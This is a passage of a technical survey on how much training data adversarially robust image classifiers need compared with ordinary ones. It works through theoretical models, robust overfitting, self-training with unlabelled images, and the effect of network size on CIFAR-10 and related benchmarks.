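For p = 3,072, √p is about 55, but this is a growth rate, not a number of examples. Schmidt and colleagues prove that one example is enough for a standard error of at most 1% when the noise level σ is at most p^(1/4)/(5√(ln 100)), which is 0.69 here. When σ is at most p^(1/4)/32, or 0.23, they prove that 64ρ²√p examples are enough for a robust error of at most 1%, for ρ between p^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. At ρ = 1/4, this comes to 222 examples. The lower bound at the same noise level is far below one example, so it doesn't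 show that robustness needs more than one.

The true requirement is also far below 222. With σ = 0.23, a single example gives a nearly perfect robust classifier, because the stored vector is almost equal to θ. Robustness needs noticeably more data only when the noise is close to the highest level at which one example is enough for standard accuracy. At σ = 4.8 and ρ = 0.5, the best learner needs nine examples for 99% robust accuracy. The theorem is useful because it shows how this number grows with p. In high dimensions, a hundredfold increase in p raises it about tenfold, ignoring the logarithmic factor, while one example remains enough for standard accuracy.

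Schmidt and colleagues mention two reasons why photographs might not require the extra data. The noise in photographs may be much smaller than the model assumes, or the learner may have prior knowledge about θ. The bound holds for a learner that has to succeed for most vectors θ, and a network's architecture already biases it towards some patterns over others.

### Binary features and a rounding step

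In the same paper's second model, standard accuracy takes as little data as in the first, but a small change to the classifier removes the need for extra data to achieve robustness. Every feature is +1 or −1. Each class has a typical value for each feature, opposite to the other class's, and a feature takes its class's typical value with probability 1/2 + τ. Nakkiran's main construction has the same form, except that the designer there knows the typical values, while here the learner has to find them.

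Suppose there are 3,072 features and τ is 0.1, so each feature is typical 60% of the time. A learner again stores one example. A new input from the same class agrees with the stored example on 52% of features on average, because both are typical with probability 0.36 and both are untypical with probability 0.16. This gives about 1,597 matching features, with a standard deviation of 28, and a majority requires more than 1,536. Labeling a new input by whether it matches the stored example on a majority of features is therefore correct 98.7% of the time.

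This comparison is a linear classifier, and an adversary who can change each feature by 0.1 almost always defeats it. The sum that decides the label averages about 123 in the right direction, and the adversary can move it by 307. A linear classifier that used the true typical values would average 614 and easily resist this adversary. Averaging about 15 examples approximates those values well enough to reach 99% robust accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues prove that for τ of order p^(−1/4), any learner that outputs a linear classifier needs at least on the order of ρ²p/ln p examples. When ρ is of the same order as τ, this is √p/ln p, much as in the Gaussian model. Once ρ exceeds 3τ, more data cannot help, because every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6.

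Rounding each feature to +1 or −1 before the comparison undoes any change smaller than 1. The classifier that rounds and then compares with one stored example therefore has a robust accuracy of 98.7%, the same as its standard accuracy. Rounding removed an approximation gap in Nakkiran's construction, and here it also removes an estimation gap. Using a function outside the linear class therefore reduces the amount of data needed here rather than increasing it.

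As in the example of alternating points, prior knowledge reduces the data needed. Here, the learner knows that features are binary and that the adversary's changes are smaller than 1. No equivalent method works in the Gaussian model, because its lower bound on the data needed applies to every learner.

### Training-set size on real images

Schmidt and colleagues tested this idea on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. They replaced a network's first layer with two fixed filters. One outputs zero unless a pixel's brightness exceeds ρ, and the other outputs zero unless it exceeds 1 − ρ. A black pixel that the adversary brightens by at most ρ therefore still gives zero. With these filters, networks needed significantly fewer training images to reach good robust accuracy. At ρ = 0.1, the filters brought robustness close to the best published at the time, without adversarial training.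 The original network could have learned the same filters, so fixing them reduced the set of functions it could represent. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, the filters made no significant difference.

In their main experiment, they trained networks on nested subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, starting from about a thousand images. The adversary could change brightness by up to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 on MNIST, by 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and by 1/255, 2/255 or 4/255 on SVHN. For each subset and test perturbation, they plotted the best accuracy over several training settings. On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took significantly more images than reaching the same standard accuracy. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

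With full training sets, robust accuracy carried over from training to test images much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained MNIST network had a robust accuracy of about 90%, with little difference between training and test images. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 47% on test images and about 50 points more on training images, the same pattern as for Mądry and colleagues' wide network.

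The SVHN curves support an estimation gap as one cause of low robust accuracy on test images, since an approximation gap would not shrink as the training set grows. But the curves compare the two tasks at the same absolute accuracy, so they don't measure sample complexity in the learning-theory sense, which concerns the distance from the best achievable error. If the lowest possible error is 1% for the ordinary task and 10% for the robust one, 90% accuracy is the best possible on the robust task but easy to reach on the ordinary one. Choosing the best training setting by test accuracy also makes the curves slightly optimistic.

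### Separated data, where accuracy can use a margin

The classes overlap in the Gaussian model, so no classifier is perfectly robust there. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021) prove in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* that learning a robust linear classifier can take more data than learning an accurate one even when a perfectly robust classifier exists.

A simplified example shows why. Each input has a height and 3,071 other coordinates, each with a hidden tilt of +0.4 or −0.4. One of these other coordinates, chosen at random, is +1 or −1, and the rest are zero. The height equals the label, which is +1 or −1, plus the chosen coordinate's value times its tilt. The adversary can change only the height, by up to 0.99.

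For standard accuracy, the learner can ignore the tilts. Positive inputs have heights of 0.6 or 1.4, and negative inputs −0.6 or −1.4. A threshold midway between any positive and any negative example lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so it makes no errors. The learner therefore needs only one example of each class, and six examples include both classes with 97% probability.

A robust classifier has to account for the tilt of every coordinate. If a coordinate has tilt 0.4 and value +1, positive inputs there have a height of 1.4, which the adversary can lower to 0.41, and negative inputs have a height of −0.6, which the adversary can raise to 0.39. The boundary therefore has to pass between 0.39 and 0.41. A linear classifier whose weights match the tilts places the boundary correctly at every coordinate. But a learner that has not seen an example with a particular coordinate can only guess its tilt.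 The guess is wrong half the time, and a wrong guess fails on at least one of the two labels, so the robust error there averages at least 25%. After 1,000 examples, the learner has not seen 72% of the coordinates, and its average robust error is at least 18%. Reducing that error to 1% takes about 10,000 examples.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar result for perturbation sets that are balls in a wide range of distance measures, including a limit on each coordinate and a limit on straight-line distance. Let A be the ratio of the data's diameter to the margin, where the margin is the largest distance that a linear boundary can keep from every input. For every learner and every m, and for any limit on A above 20, some distribution within that limit has these two properties:

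- A perfectly robust linear classifier exists, but the learner's expected robust error is at least of order p/m.
- The linear classifier with the widest margin on the sample has an expected standard error of at most order A²/m.

The second bound doesn't involve p. With A = 21 and p = 3,072, and ignoring constants, the two bounds are 3,072/m and 441/m.

The gap in their theorem also has a different source from the gap in the Gaussian results. They compare their theorem with a 2020 analysis by Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, who showed that for Gaussian classes in general, the gap is at least the lowest possible robust error divided by the lowest possible standard error. In that setting, robust learning needs more data because it is the noisier task. With separated data, both errors are zero. The gap arises because many linear classifiers are accurate but very few are robust, and only inputs close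 to the margin distinguish the robust ones from the rest.

#### A little extra separation removes the dimension

The hard distributions have no gap between the perturbation sets of the two classes. If there is a gap, a version of the perceptron that trains on attacked inputs avoids the dependence on p. It starts with all weights at zero and goes through the examples once. For each example, it finds the perturbation z that is worst for the current weights, and adds yz to the weights if the classifier gets z wrong.

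The usual proof for the perceptron still works. Suppose some boundary through the origin keeps a distance of at least g from every perturbed input, and no perturbed input is longer than R. Each correction moves the algorithm's weights at least g further in the direction of that boundary's weights and raises their squared length by at most R². After c corrections, the weights have moved at least cg in that direction, but their length is at most R√c, so c is at most (R/g)². If R/g is 20, the algorithm makes at most 400 corrections however many examples it sees. Over 40,000 examples, its classifiers therefore have an average robust error of at most 1% on the next example.

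Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe this bound as independent of the dimension p, but R can depend on p. If the adversary can change every coordinate by ρ, a perturbation can be as long as ρ√p, which adds to R and reduces g. The bound is independent of p only if the data stay well separated after such perturbations. It also requires a linear boundary that is robust on all inputs, and photographs of different objects have no such boundary in pixel space.

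### When the training sample shows every classifier's robust error

These lower bounds hold for specially chosen distributions. Upper bounds for RERM cover every distribution and usually depend on v, the VC dimension of the functions that indicate robust errors. They are called uniform-convergence bounds because they apply to every classifier in the class at once.

#### Linear classifiers

Robustness doesn't raise the data requirement for halfspaces, which are linear classifiers with an adjustable offset. *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) proves that v is p + 1, the same as the ordinary VC dimension, whenever the adversary's possible moves form a bounded, convex and symmetric set. Limits on the change to each coordinate and limits on straight-line distance both meet this condition.

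The adversary lowers the margin of every input by the same amount. A linear classifier with weights a and offset b makes no robust error on (x, y) when its margin, y(a·x − b), exceeds s, the largest change in a·x that the adversary can cause. The surplus is the margin minus s.

Now take any p + 2 labelled inputs. Some multipliers, not all zero, make both the weighted sum of the inputs and the sum of the multipliers themselves equal to zero, because this imposes only p + 1 equations on p + 2 unknowns. Multiply each of these multipliers by the input's label, and if necessary reverse all the signs, so that the results c₁, …, c_{p+2} have a sum of at least zero. The terms with a and b cancel, which leaves

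c₁ · surplus₁ + … + c_{p+2} · surplus_{p+2} = −s · (c₁ + … + c_{p+2}) ≤ 0.

If a classifier were robust exactly on the inputs with positive c, the left side would be positive, which is impossible. So no set of p + 2 inputs can show every pattern of robust errors, and v is therefore at most p + 1.

If the adversary can change some features without limit, v is smaller, because a robust classifier has to ignore those features. For example, v falls from 3,073 to 2,073 when the adversary has unlimited control over 1,000 of 3,072 features. For other classes, Cullina and colleagues construct examples in which v is larger or smaller than d_VC by any amount.

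#### A limited number of perturbations

If each input has at most k perturbations, v is at most of order d_VC · log k, by the counting argument in the opening section. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2021), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, attribute this logarithmic dependence to Montasser and colleagues and prove a different bound, which holds simultaneously for all mixtures of hypotheses as well as single ones. Its estimation error is of order √(k · d_VC/m), up to logarithmic factors, so about k · d_VC/ε² examples suffice for an error of ε. (Their stated sample size has √(k · d_VC) in place of k · d_VC, which doesn't follow from their error bound.) With d_VC = 10 and k = 100, and ignoring constants, the factor that multiplies 1/ε² is about 46 for single hypotheses and 1,000 for mixtures.

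The higher figure is an upper bound for a learner that might output any mixture, so it does not mean that mixtures need more data. The 2026 bagging learners also output combinations of hypotheses, but their bounds do not include k, because the proofs cover only the combinations those learners produce.

#### Linear classifiers with a limit on their weights

The VC dimension of halfspaces is 3,073 for CIFAR-10 images, but a linear classifier with a wide margin needs far fewer examples than that suggests. Bounds that account for the margin use Rademacher complexity and restrict the length of the weight vector. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Yin and colleagues in which requiring robustness can increase Rademacher complexity by a factor that grows with the input dimension.

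The increase is easy to derive when the adversary has a limit of ρ per coordinate. If inputs have length at most B and weights have length at most 1, the ordinary complexity is at most B/√m. The adversary lowers each margin by ρ times the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum can be as large as √p for weights of length 1. The bound therefore rises to

(B + ρ√p)/√m.

With B and ρ fixed, the second term dominates as p grows. On CIFAR-10, though, perturbations of 8/255 add only about 13% to the bound, because the longest permitted perturbation is about 0.13 times the typical length of a centred image. Offsetting that increase takes about 27% more examples. If the learner limits the sum of the absolute weights instead of the length of the weight vector, the extra term is ρ/√m, which doesn't depend on p. These are all upper bounds, so they allow for a gap between the two tasks but don't prove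 that one exists.

### How the adversary's budget decides what is learnable

In the Gaussian model, the number of examples needed grows with the square of the adversary's budget, but in some other problems it grows exponentially. Pascale Gourdeau and colleagues proved in 2019 that increasing the budget can make a simple, learnable class of rules unlearnable in practice.

Suppose inputs are strings of p random bits, and the correct label is 1 if every bit in some hidden set is 1, and 0 otherwise. The adversary can flip b bits, and a classifier makes an error if its answer differs from the true label of the altered string. Let the hidden set contain 2b bits. A random string has label 1 with probability 2^(−2b), so always answering 0 has almost perfect standard accuracy.

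However, at least half of all strings have no more than b zeros in the hidden set. The adversary can flip these zeros to ones, and the true label becomes 1. A robust classifier therefore has to know which bits matter. Until the learner sees an example with label 1, it can hardly distinguish one possible hidden set from another. If two non-overlapping sets are equally plausible, any label the classifier gives the altered string is wrong for one of them, so the average robust error is about 25% or more.

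A learner needs about 4^b examples to see one with label 1. That is about a thousand for b = 5 and about a trillion for b = 20. The number of examples needed stays polynomial in p only if b grows no faster than the logarithm of p, and Gourdeau and colleagues prove that these rules are learnable for budgets up to that size when the bits are random. Hidden sets much larger than 2b are then harmless, because the adversary can rarely set all their bits to 1. Smaller sets produce enough examples with label 1 to learn from.

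They also prove that without assumptions about the distribution, an adversary who can flip one bit makes every non-trivial class unlearnable. This doesn't contradict the 2026 theorems, which define an error differently. Suppose all the probability is on a single string, and two rules agree there but disagree after one flip. No amount of data reveals the true label of the flipped string. If the flipped string keeps the original label, as in the 2026 theorems and most work on images, one example is enough to determine its label.

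### Ignoring a small share of perturbations

Many of these difficulties come from perturbations that are extremely rare among those the adversary could choose. In 2022, Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed probabilistic robustness, which counts an example as an error only if the classifier is wrong on more than a chosen share of its perturbations.

In the Gaussian model, this change almost eliminates the need for more data, because the extra data protects against less than a billionth of the perturbations. For the learner that stores one example, with p = 3,072, σ = 4.8 and ρ = 0.5, changing each coordinate by a random amount up to 0.5 typically moves the deciding sum by about 78, whereas the worst perturbation moves it by about 6,000. If an example counts as an error only when more than one perturbation in a billion causes a mistake, the classifier is right on 97.5% of inputs, compared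 with 98.9% with no perturbations and 1.4% against an adversary.

The class on which every proper learner fails has the same feature. Each weak spot is a single point, so a perturbation drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero chance of hitting it. Under such perturbations, every hypothesis in the small version has zero error, so any proper learner succeeds.

Relaxing the definition of robustness doesn't always restore proper learning. Vinod Raman, Unique Subedi and Ambuj Tewari proved in 2023 that proper learners can still fail on classes of finite VC dimension when robustness is defined by a strict cutoff on the share of perturbations misclassified. They also gave other relaxations under which proper learners need close to the ordinary number of examples. Proper learning is easier if the penalty changes gradually with that share, because a few hundred random perturbations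 per example then estimate the penalty to within several percentage points, much as if the adversary had only a few hundred options.

These relaxations suit random disturbances such as sensor noise, but they give little protection against an opponent who searches for the worst perturbation. The one-example classifier that passes the billionth test fails against such an opponent 98.6% of the time.

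### Why equal worst cases are compatible with a gap

The theorems by Montasser and by Hanneke and Shaeiri compare the number of examples that ordinary learning needs on its hardest distribution with the number that robust learning needs on its hardest distribution, which may be a different one. Schmidt et al. and Bhattacharjee et al. compare the two tasks on the same distribution, and they choose one on which ordinary learning is unusually easy.

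| Result | Distribution | Benchmark | Permitted output | Extra data for robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging theorems of 2026 | Hardest for each task | Best member of a class with VC dimension d_VC | Vote or thresholded score over the class | None in order, apart from a logarithm in Montasser's agnostic bound |
| Cullina and colleagues, halfspaces | Hardest for each task | Best halfspace | Halfspace | None in order, up to a logarithm |
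| Schmidt and colleagues, Gaussian classes | Same for both tasks | 99% accuracy | Any classifier | Factor of order ρ²√p, up to a logarithm |
| Schmidt and colleagues, binary features | Same for both tasks | 99% accuracy | Linear classifier | Factor of order √p for ρ of order τ, up to a logarithm |
| Schmidt and colleagues, binary features | Same for both tasks | 99% accuracy | Linear classifier after rounding | None |
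| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, separated data | Same for both tasks, with a wide margin | Perfectly robust linear classifier | Any classifier | Factor of order p for a fixed ratio A |

Linear classifiers on 3,072 coordinates have a VC dimension of 3,073. For an error of 1% in the realizable case, the classical rate therefore gives an upper bound of about 307,000 examples for both ordinary and robust learning, ignoring constants. In the example with hidden tilts, ordinary learning takes six examples and robust learning about 10,000. In the Gaussian example with σ = 4.8 and ρ = 0.5, ordinary learning takes about one example and robust learning about nine. All four numbers are below the upper bound, so they are consistent with the theorems.

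Ordinary learning can also need many examples. If there is one input on each of the 3,072 axes, a linear classifier can produce any combination of labels on them. When the labels are unrelated, examples from some axes give no information about the others, so a learner has to see nearly every input to classify them accurately, with or without an adversary. Adding an adversary therefore need not make the worst case any harder.

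For someone with a particular data set, the relevant comparison is usually the one on a single distribution. Ordinary training on photographs needs far fewer examples than the worst-case rates suggest, so photographs must have structure that makes ordinary learning easy. The theorems of 2026 guarantee only that a voting learner that can carry out RERM exactly needs at most on the order of as many examples as an ordinary learner needs on its hardest distribution. They don't guarantee that the structure that makes ordinary learning easy also makes robust learning easy.

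## Do more data and larger models close the gap in practice?

Only experiments can show whether the structure of photographs also makes robust learning easy. An experiment can change the amount of data, the size of the network or the length of training, but many published comparisons change several of these together. Training length needs particular care because an adversarially trained network can become less robust as training continues.

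### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks usually do no worse on test images when training continues long after they fit the training set. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks behave differently. They trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255 per pixel value. The training ran for 200 passes through the data, with a tenfold cut in step size after 100 passes and another after 150. Robust error on test images dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then climbed to 51.4% by the end, while robust error on training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting, and it appeared on every data set they tried:

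| Images | Lowest robust error | Final robust error | Standard error at the lowest point | Final standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell by 8.2 points during the second half of training, while standard accuracy rose by half a point. The ImageNet figures come from further training a network that other researchers had released, and its final errors fluctuated widely.

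The architecture is the same at the lowest point and at the end, so the approximation gap is the same too. The whole rise in robust error is therefore a rise in the estimation gap. A weak training attack isn't the explanation either, because Rice and colleagues used the same attack in training and testing. (Training with a one-step attack can cause a separate failure, "catastrophic overfitting", in which the network learns to resist only that attack. A stronger attack exposes this even on the training images, whereas robust overfitting is invisible there.)

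The simplest remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images, saved the network repeatedly during training and kept the version that was most robust on the held-out images. For ResNet-18, a smaller network, this version had a robust error of 46.9% on the test images, compared with 46.7% for the best saved version.

Early stopping also accounts for most of the large apparent advantage of TRADES over plain adversarial training. The published robust error of 43.4% for TRADES on CIFAR-10 came from a network saved soon after the first cut in step size. When Rice and colleagues trained with TRADES to the end, the robust error rose to 50.6%. Plain adversarial training of the same architecture, also stopped at its best point, reached 42.3% under the same attack.

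On ResNet-18, the other standard remedies tested all did worse than early stopping. They included penalising large weights, masking a square of each training image and blending pairs of images, and their robust errors at the end of training were between 48.8% and 55.2%. Only extra data helped substantially. With 500,000 additional unlabelled images and early stopping, robust error fell to 40.2%. That figure slightly understates the error, because it is the lowest point of a noisy curve measured on the test set.

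Rice and colleagues also varied the network's width separately from the length of training. At every width, the final network was less robust than the best version saved during training. As width increased, the final network's robust error rose and then fell, while the lowest robust error reached during training kept falling. Extra training hurt robustness here and extra parameters improved it, although both let a network fit its training set more closely.

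### How correctly labelled examples can lower accuracy

Robust overfitting mainly lowers robust accuracy, so it doesn't explain why adversarially trained networks do worse on unaltered images. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) propose an explanation that holds even when the hypothesis class contains a perfect function and every perturbed example has the correct label. They study linear regression, in which the learner predicts a number by multiplying each coordinate of the input by a weight and adding the results. With fewer examples than weights, many choices of weights fit the data exactly, and their learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squares.

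In their three-dimensional example, the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The coordinates of a new input are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variances 1, 10 and 1. The adversary can add (1, 1, −1) to an input or subtract it, which never changes the correct output, since 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The learner has one training example, the input (0, 0, 1) with output 1.

An ordinary learner chooses the weights (0, 0, 1). Adversarial training adds the perturbed inputs (1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 2), whose correct output is also 1. These force the first two weights to sum to 1, and the smallest such weights are 0.5 and 0.5. This moves the first weight towards its true value of 1 but the second away from its true value of 0. Mistakes in the second weight add more error because the second coordinate varies more. The errors below are mean squared errors, and the robust error uses the worst permitted perturbation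 of each input.

| Learner | Weights | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 3.60 |
| With perturbed examples | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Robust self-training | (0.91, 0.09, 1) | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The extra examples are correct, but they don't determine every weight, and the learner's preference for small weights leads to a higher standard error here. If the first two coordinates varied equally, with variance 1, the perturbed examples would lower the standard error from 1 to 0.5. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that correct extra examples never raise standard error when all coordinates are uncorrelated and vary equally. Extra examples also do no harm when the training data already determine every weight. The trade-off in this example therefore comes from having too little data.

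Their remedy, robust self-training, uses unlabelled inputs. An ordinary model first labels them, and a second model then trains for robustness on both the original examples and the newly labelled ones. In the regression version, the second model must fit the original examples exactly and give the same output for every permitted perturbation of an input. Among the models that do this, the learner picks the one whose outputs on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's.

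In the example, the weights must have the form (a, 1 − a, 1). The mean squared difference between this model's outputs and the ordinary model's is a² + 10(1 − a)², which is lowest at a = 10/11. The second coordinate varies more in the unlabelled inputs, so the learner keeps that coordinate's weight small. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for noiseless regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the standard error of robust self-training never exceeds the ordinary learner's and its robust error equals its standard error.

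On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced standard accuracy by less as they increased the number of labelled training images. This is consistent with the linear regression account, although the measurement comes from neural networks.

### Adding unlabelled images

Robust self-training was originally meant to supply the additional examples that robustness can require. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) analysed it in the model with two Gaussian classes and an unknown centre. In the earlier example with 3,072 coordinates, σ = 4.8 and ρ = 0.5, a single labelled example gives a classifier that is right on 98.9% of unaltered inputs but almost never robust. If this classifier labels 16 new inputs, it will usually get at least 15 right. Multiplying each input by its guessed label and averaging the results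 gives a new classifier with a robust accuracy of about 99.5%, compared with 99.7% if all 16 labels were correct.

So in this model, robustness requires more inputs but hardly any more labels. Let n₀ be the number of labelled examples that brings standard error down to at most a third. If ρ²√(p/n₀) is large enough, Carmon and colleagues prove that 4ρ²√(pn₀) labelled examples bring robust error down to 0.1%. Self-training achieves the same with n₀ labelled examples and 288ρ²√(pn₀) unlabelled ones. The constant 288 comes from the proof and is probably pessimistic, judging by the example with 16 inputs.

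Irrelevant unlabelled inputs increase the amount of data the method needs. If only half of the unlabelled inputs contain any information about the classes, the analysis requires twice as many relevant inputs as before, and so four times as many inputs in total.

For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 itself came, and used a classifier to select suitable ones. Self-training with the TRADES loss gave a standard accuracy of 89.7% and a robust accuracy of 62.5% under the strongest attack they tried. Raghunathan and colleagues later used the same images to compare several training methods on one architecture, with a 20-step attack and a limit of 8/255:

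| Training method | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Plain adversarial training | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Plain adversarial training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images raised standard and robust accuracy for both TRADES and plain adversarial training. Ordinary training also benefits from them, so a fair comparison uses the same images for all three methods. With eleven times as many images, the standard accuracy lost relative to ordinary training falls from 11.2 to 6.7 points for TRADES and from 7.9 to 4.6 points for plain adversarial training.

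Robust overfitting complicates the comparison for plain adversarial training. The 45.8% is Mądry and colleagues' published figure, but Rice and colleagues got between 56.8% and 57.7%, depending on how they implemented the attack, from the same architecture and the original 50,000 images just by stopping training early. Compared with those results, the unlabelled images added only one or two points of robust accuracy, though they added nearly six points of standard accuracy. The 7.7-point gain for TRADES is more convincing, because the published TRADES network was already trained with early stopping.

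Carmon and colleagues tested on SVHN whether the labels or the images mattered more. They removed the labels from its 531,000 extra training images and used self-training instead. Robust accuracy was 4 to 10 points higher than with the 73,000 labelled images alone, and restoring the true labels added at most one point.

Robustness to some perturbations does not reduce standard accuracy, even without extra data. When the adversary could rotate CIFAR-10 images by up to 30 degrees and shift them slightly, Raghunathan and colleagues found that training on the worst of ten random changes raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. Adding self-training raised standard accuracy to 95.8% and robust accuracy from 73.9% to 75.1%.

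Few data sets come with a large pool of similar images. In 2021, Sven Gowal and colleagues proposed using images from a generative model instead. Carmon and colleagues' analysis of irrelevant inputs suggests that the quality of generated images matters as well as their number, since an image with no recognisable object gives the learner no information about the classes.

### When more data widens the gap

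Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that more data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models. Whether the gap ever closes again depends on the size of the perturbations.

The argument is easiest to follow with one feature. The label y is +1 or −1, and the feature x is Gaussian with mean y and standard deviation 2. The learner chooses a weight w between −1 and 1, and its score on an example is wyx, which is positive when the prediction is correct. Let a be the average of yx over the training examples. The ordinary learner sets w to 1 if a is positive and to −1 if a is negative.

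An adversary with a budget of ρ lowers the score by ρ|w|. The robust learner therefore makes the same choice as the ordinary one when |a| is larger than ρ. Otherwise it sets w to zero and ignores the feature. The table gives the difference between the two learners' average scores on unaltered inputs.

| Training examples | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
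| 16 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| 400 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

With very few examples, the ordinary learner often gets the sign wrong, so ignoring the feature costs the robust learner little. As the sample grows, the ordinary learner gets better at using the feature, and the gap widens. If ρ is below the feature's mean of 1, the average a eventually settles above ρ, the robust learner starts using the feature too, and the gap closes. If ρ is above 1, the robust learner becomes ever more certain to ignore the feature, and the gap never closes. (Chen and colleagues give limits twice as large, which would require the robust learner to reverse the weight rather than set it to zero. The factor doesn't affect when the gap grows or shrinks.)

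With several features, the gap first widens and then narrows if ρ is below the smallest mean, and it widens with every added example if ρ is above the largest. For a feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the widening phase lasts for on the order of (σ/μ)² · ln(1/(1 − ρ/μ)) examples. This number grows without limit as ρ approaches μ, so predicting when the gap will start to close requires knowing the distribution.

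These theorems concern average scores, not accuracy, so the accuracy gap could follow a different curve. When ρ exceeds a feature's mean, the adversary can erase it, so the extra data only reveals a loss that every robust classifier of this type must incur on this distribution.

In another 2020 paper, Min and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about standard error. As Raghunathan and colleagues summarise it, perturbations large enough to change the correct answer create a trade-off that persists even with unlimited data. With smaller perturbations, the gap first grows as data increases, then shrinks and disappears. Min and colleagues tested this only in simulations.

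Experiments on images have found that more data can either narrow the gap or widen it. The gap on CIFAR-10 narrowed as Raghunathan and colleagues added labelled images, which matches the later phase for small perturbations. On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved standard accuracy when they used few training images and reduced it only when they used more. This could be the widening phase, or the perturbations could have permanently erased useful features. Distinguishing between these explanations would require larger training sets than the existing ones.

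### Larger networks

Isolating the effect of network size requires keeping the data and training method fixed. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Robust Alignment* while testing a new training method. They trained ResNet-18 and a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, averaged three runs for each and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

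| Images and method | Standard accuracy, smaller network | Standard accuracy, larger network | Robust accuracy, smaller network | Robust accuracy, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training | 82.9% | 87.5% | 46.7% | 51.0% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 79.7% | 85.4% | 47.6% | 51.9% |
| CIFAR-100, plain adversarial training | 56.6% | 60.0% | 25.0% | 27.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, plain adversarial training | 46.3% | 47.8% | 17.1% | 20.0% |

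The larger network is better on both measures in every row. But ordinary networks also improve with size, so this alone doesn't mean that larger networks lose less accuracy when trained for robustness. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies Bunzel collected for ordinary networks are 93.0% for ResNet-18 and 96.0% for WideResNet-28-10. Plain adversarial training lowers these by 10.1 points for the smaller network and 8.5 for the larger one.

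On CIFAR-100, the corresponding accuracies with ordinary training are 72.9% and 80.8%, so the accuracy lost to adversarial training rises from 16.4 to 20.8 points. Ordinary training gained more from the larger network than adversarial training did. These differences are as rough as Bunzel's other comparisons, and the smaller CIFAR-100 baseline is a variant of ResNet-18.

The effect of size is even less predictable across different types of network. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) adversarially trained an image transformer on CIFAR-10. The transformer had about 86 million parameters and was pretrained on ImageNet. It reached a standard accuracy of 85.0% and a robust accuracy of 43.6% under a 20-step attack. The much smaller ResNet-18 that Wang, Ye and colleagues trained from scratch had a robust accuracy of 50.3% under a longer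 attack of 100 steps. The law of robustness requires enough parameters for a smooth fit, but having them evidently doesn't ensure that training finds one.

#### Estimating a ceiling

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' wide network to 75.28% for the leading model on RobustBench. Architectures, training sets and training methods all changed in between, so the rise cannot be credited to any one of them. The leaderboard also includes combinations of networks. Its most accurate entry on unaltered images, MixedNUTS, pairs a robust classifier with an ordinary one and reaches 95.2%.

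One way to separate the causes is to train many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fit a formula to the results, known as a scaling law. A common form is

error = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training examples, and the other letters are constants to estimate. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. For robust error, E is at least the robust floor, but it can be higher if the training method is imperfect.

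Estimates of E are sensitive to small measurement errors. Suppose two successive tenfold increases in scale lower robust error from 50% to 40% and then to 33%. The second improvement is 0.7 times the first. If that ratio holds, all later improvements add up to about 16 points, and robust accuracy levels off at about 83%. If the last measurement were 32% instead, the ratio would be 0.8, the later improvements would add up to 32 points, and the predicted ceiling on robust accuracy would be 100%. A convincing estimate needs many measurements over a wide range of scales.

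*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) combines scaling laws with a human evaluation, which helps to interpret a ceiling on robustness. If people also misread an attacked photograph, its original label may no longer be correct, and there is no reason to expect a larger network to recover it. Errors on photographs that people read easily point to a weakness in the network or its training.

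### Changing the training method

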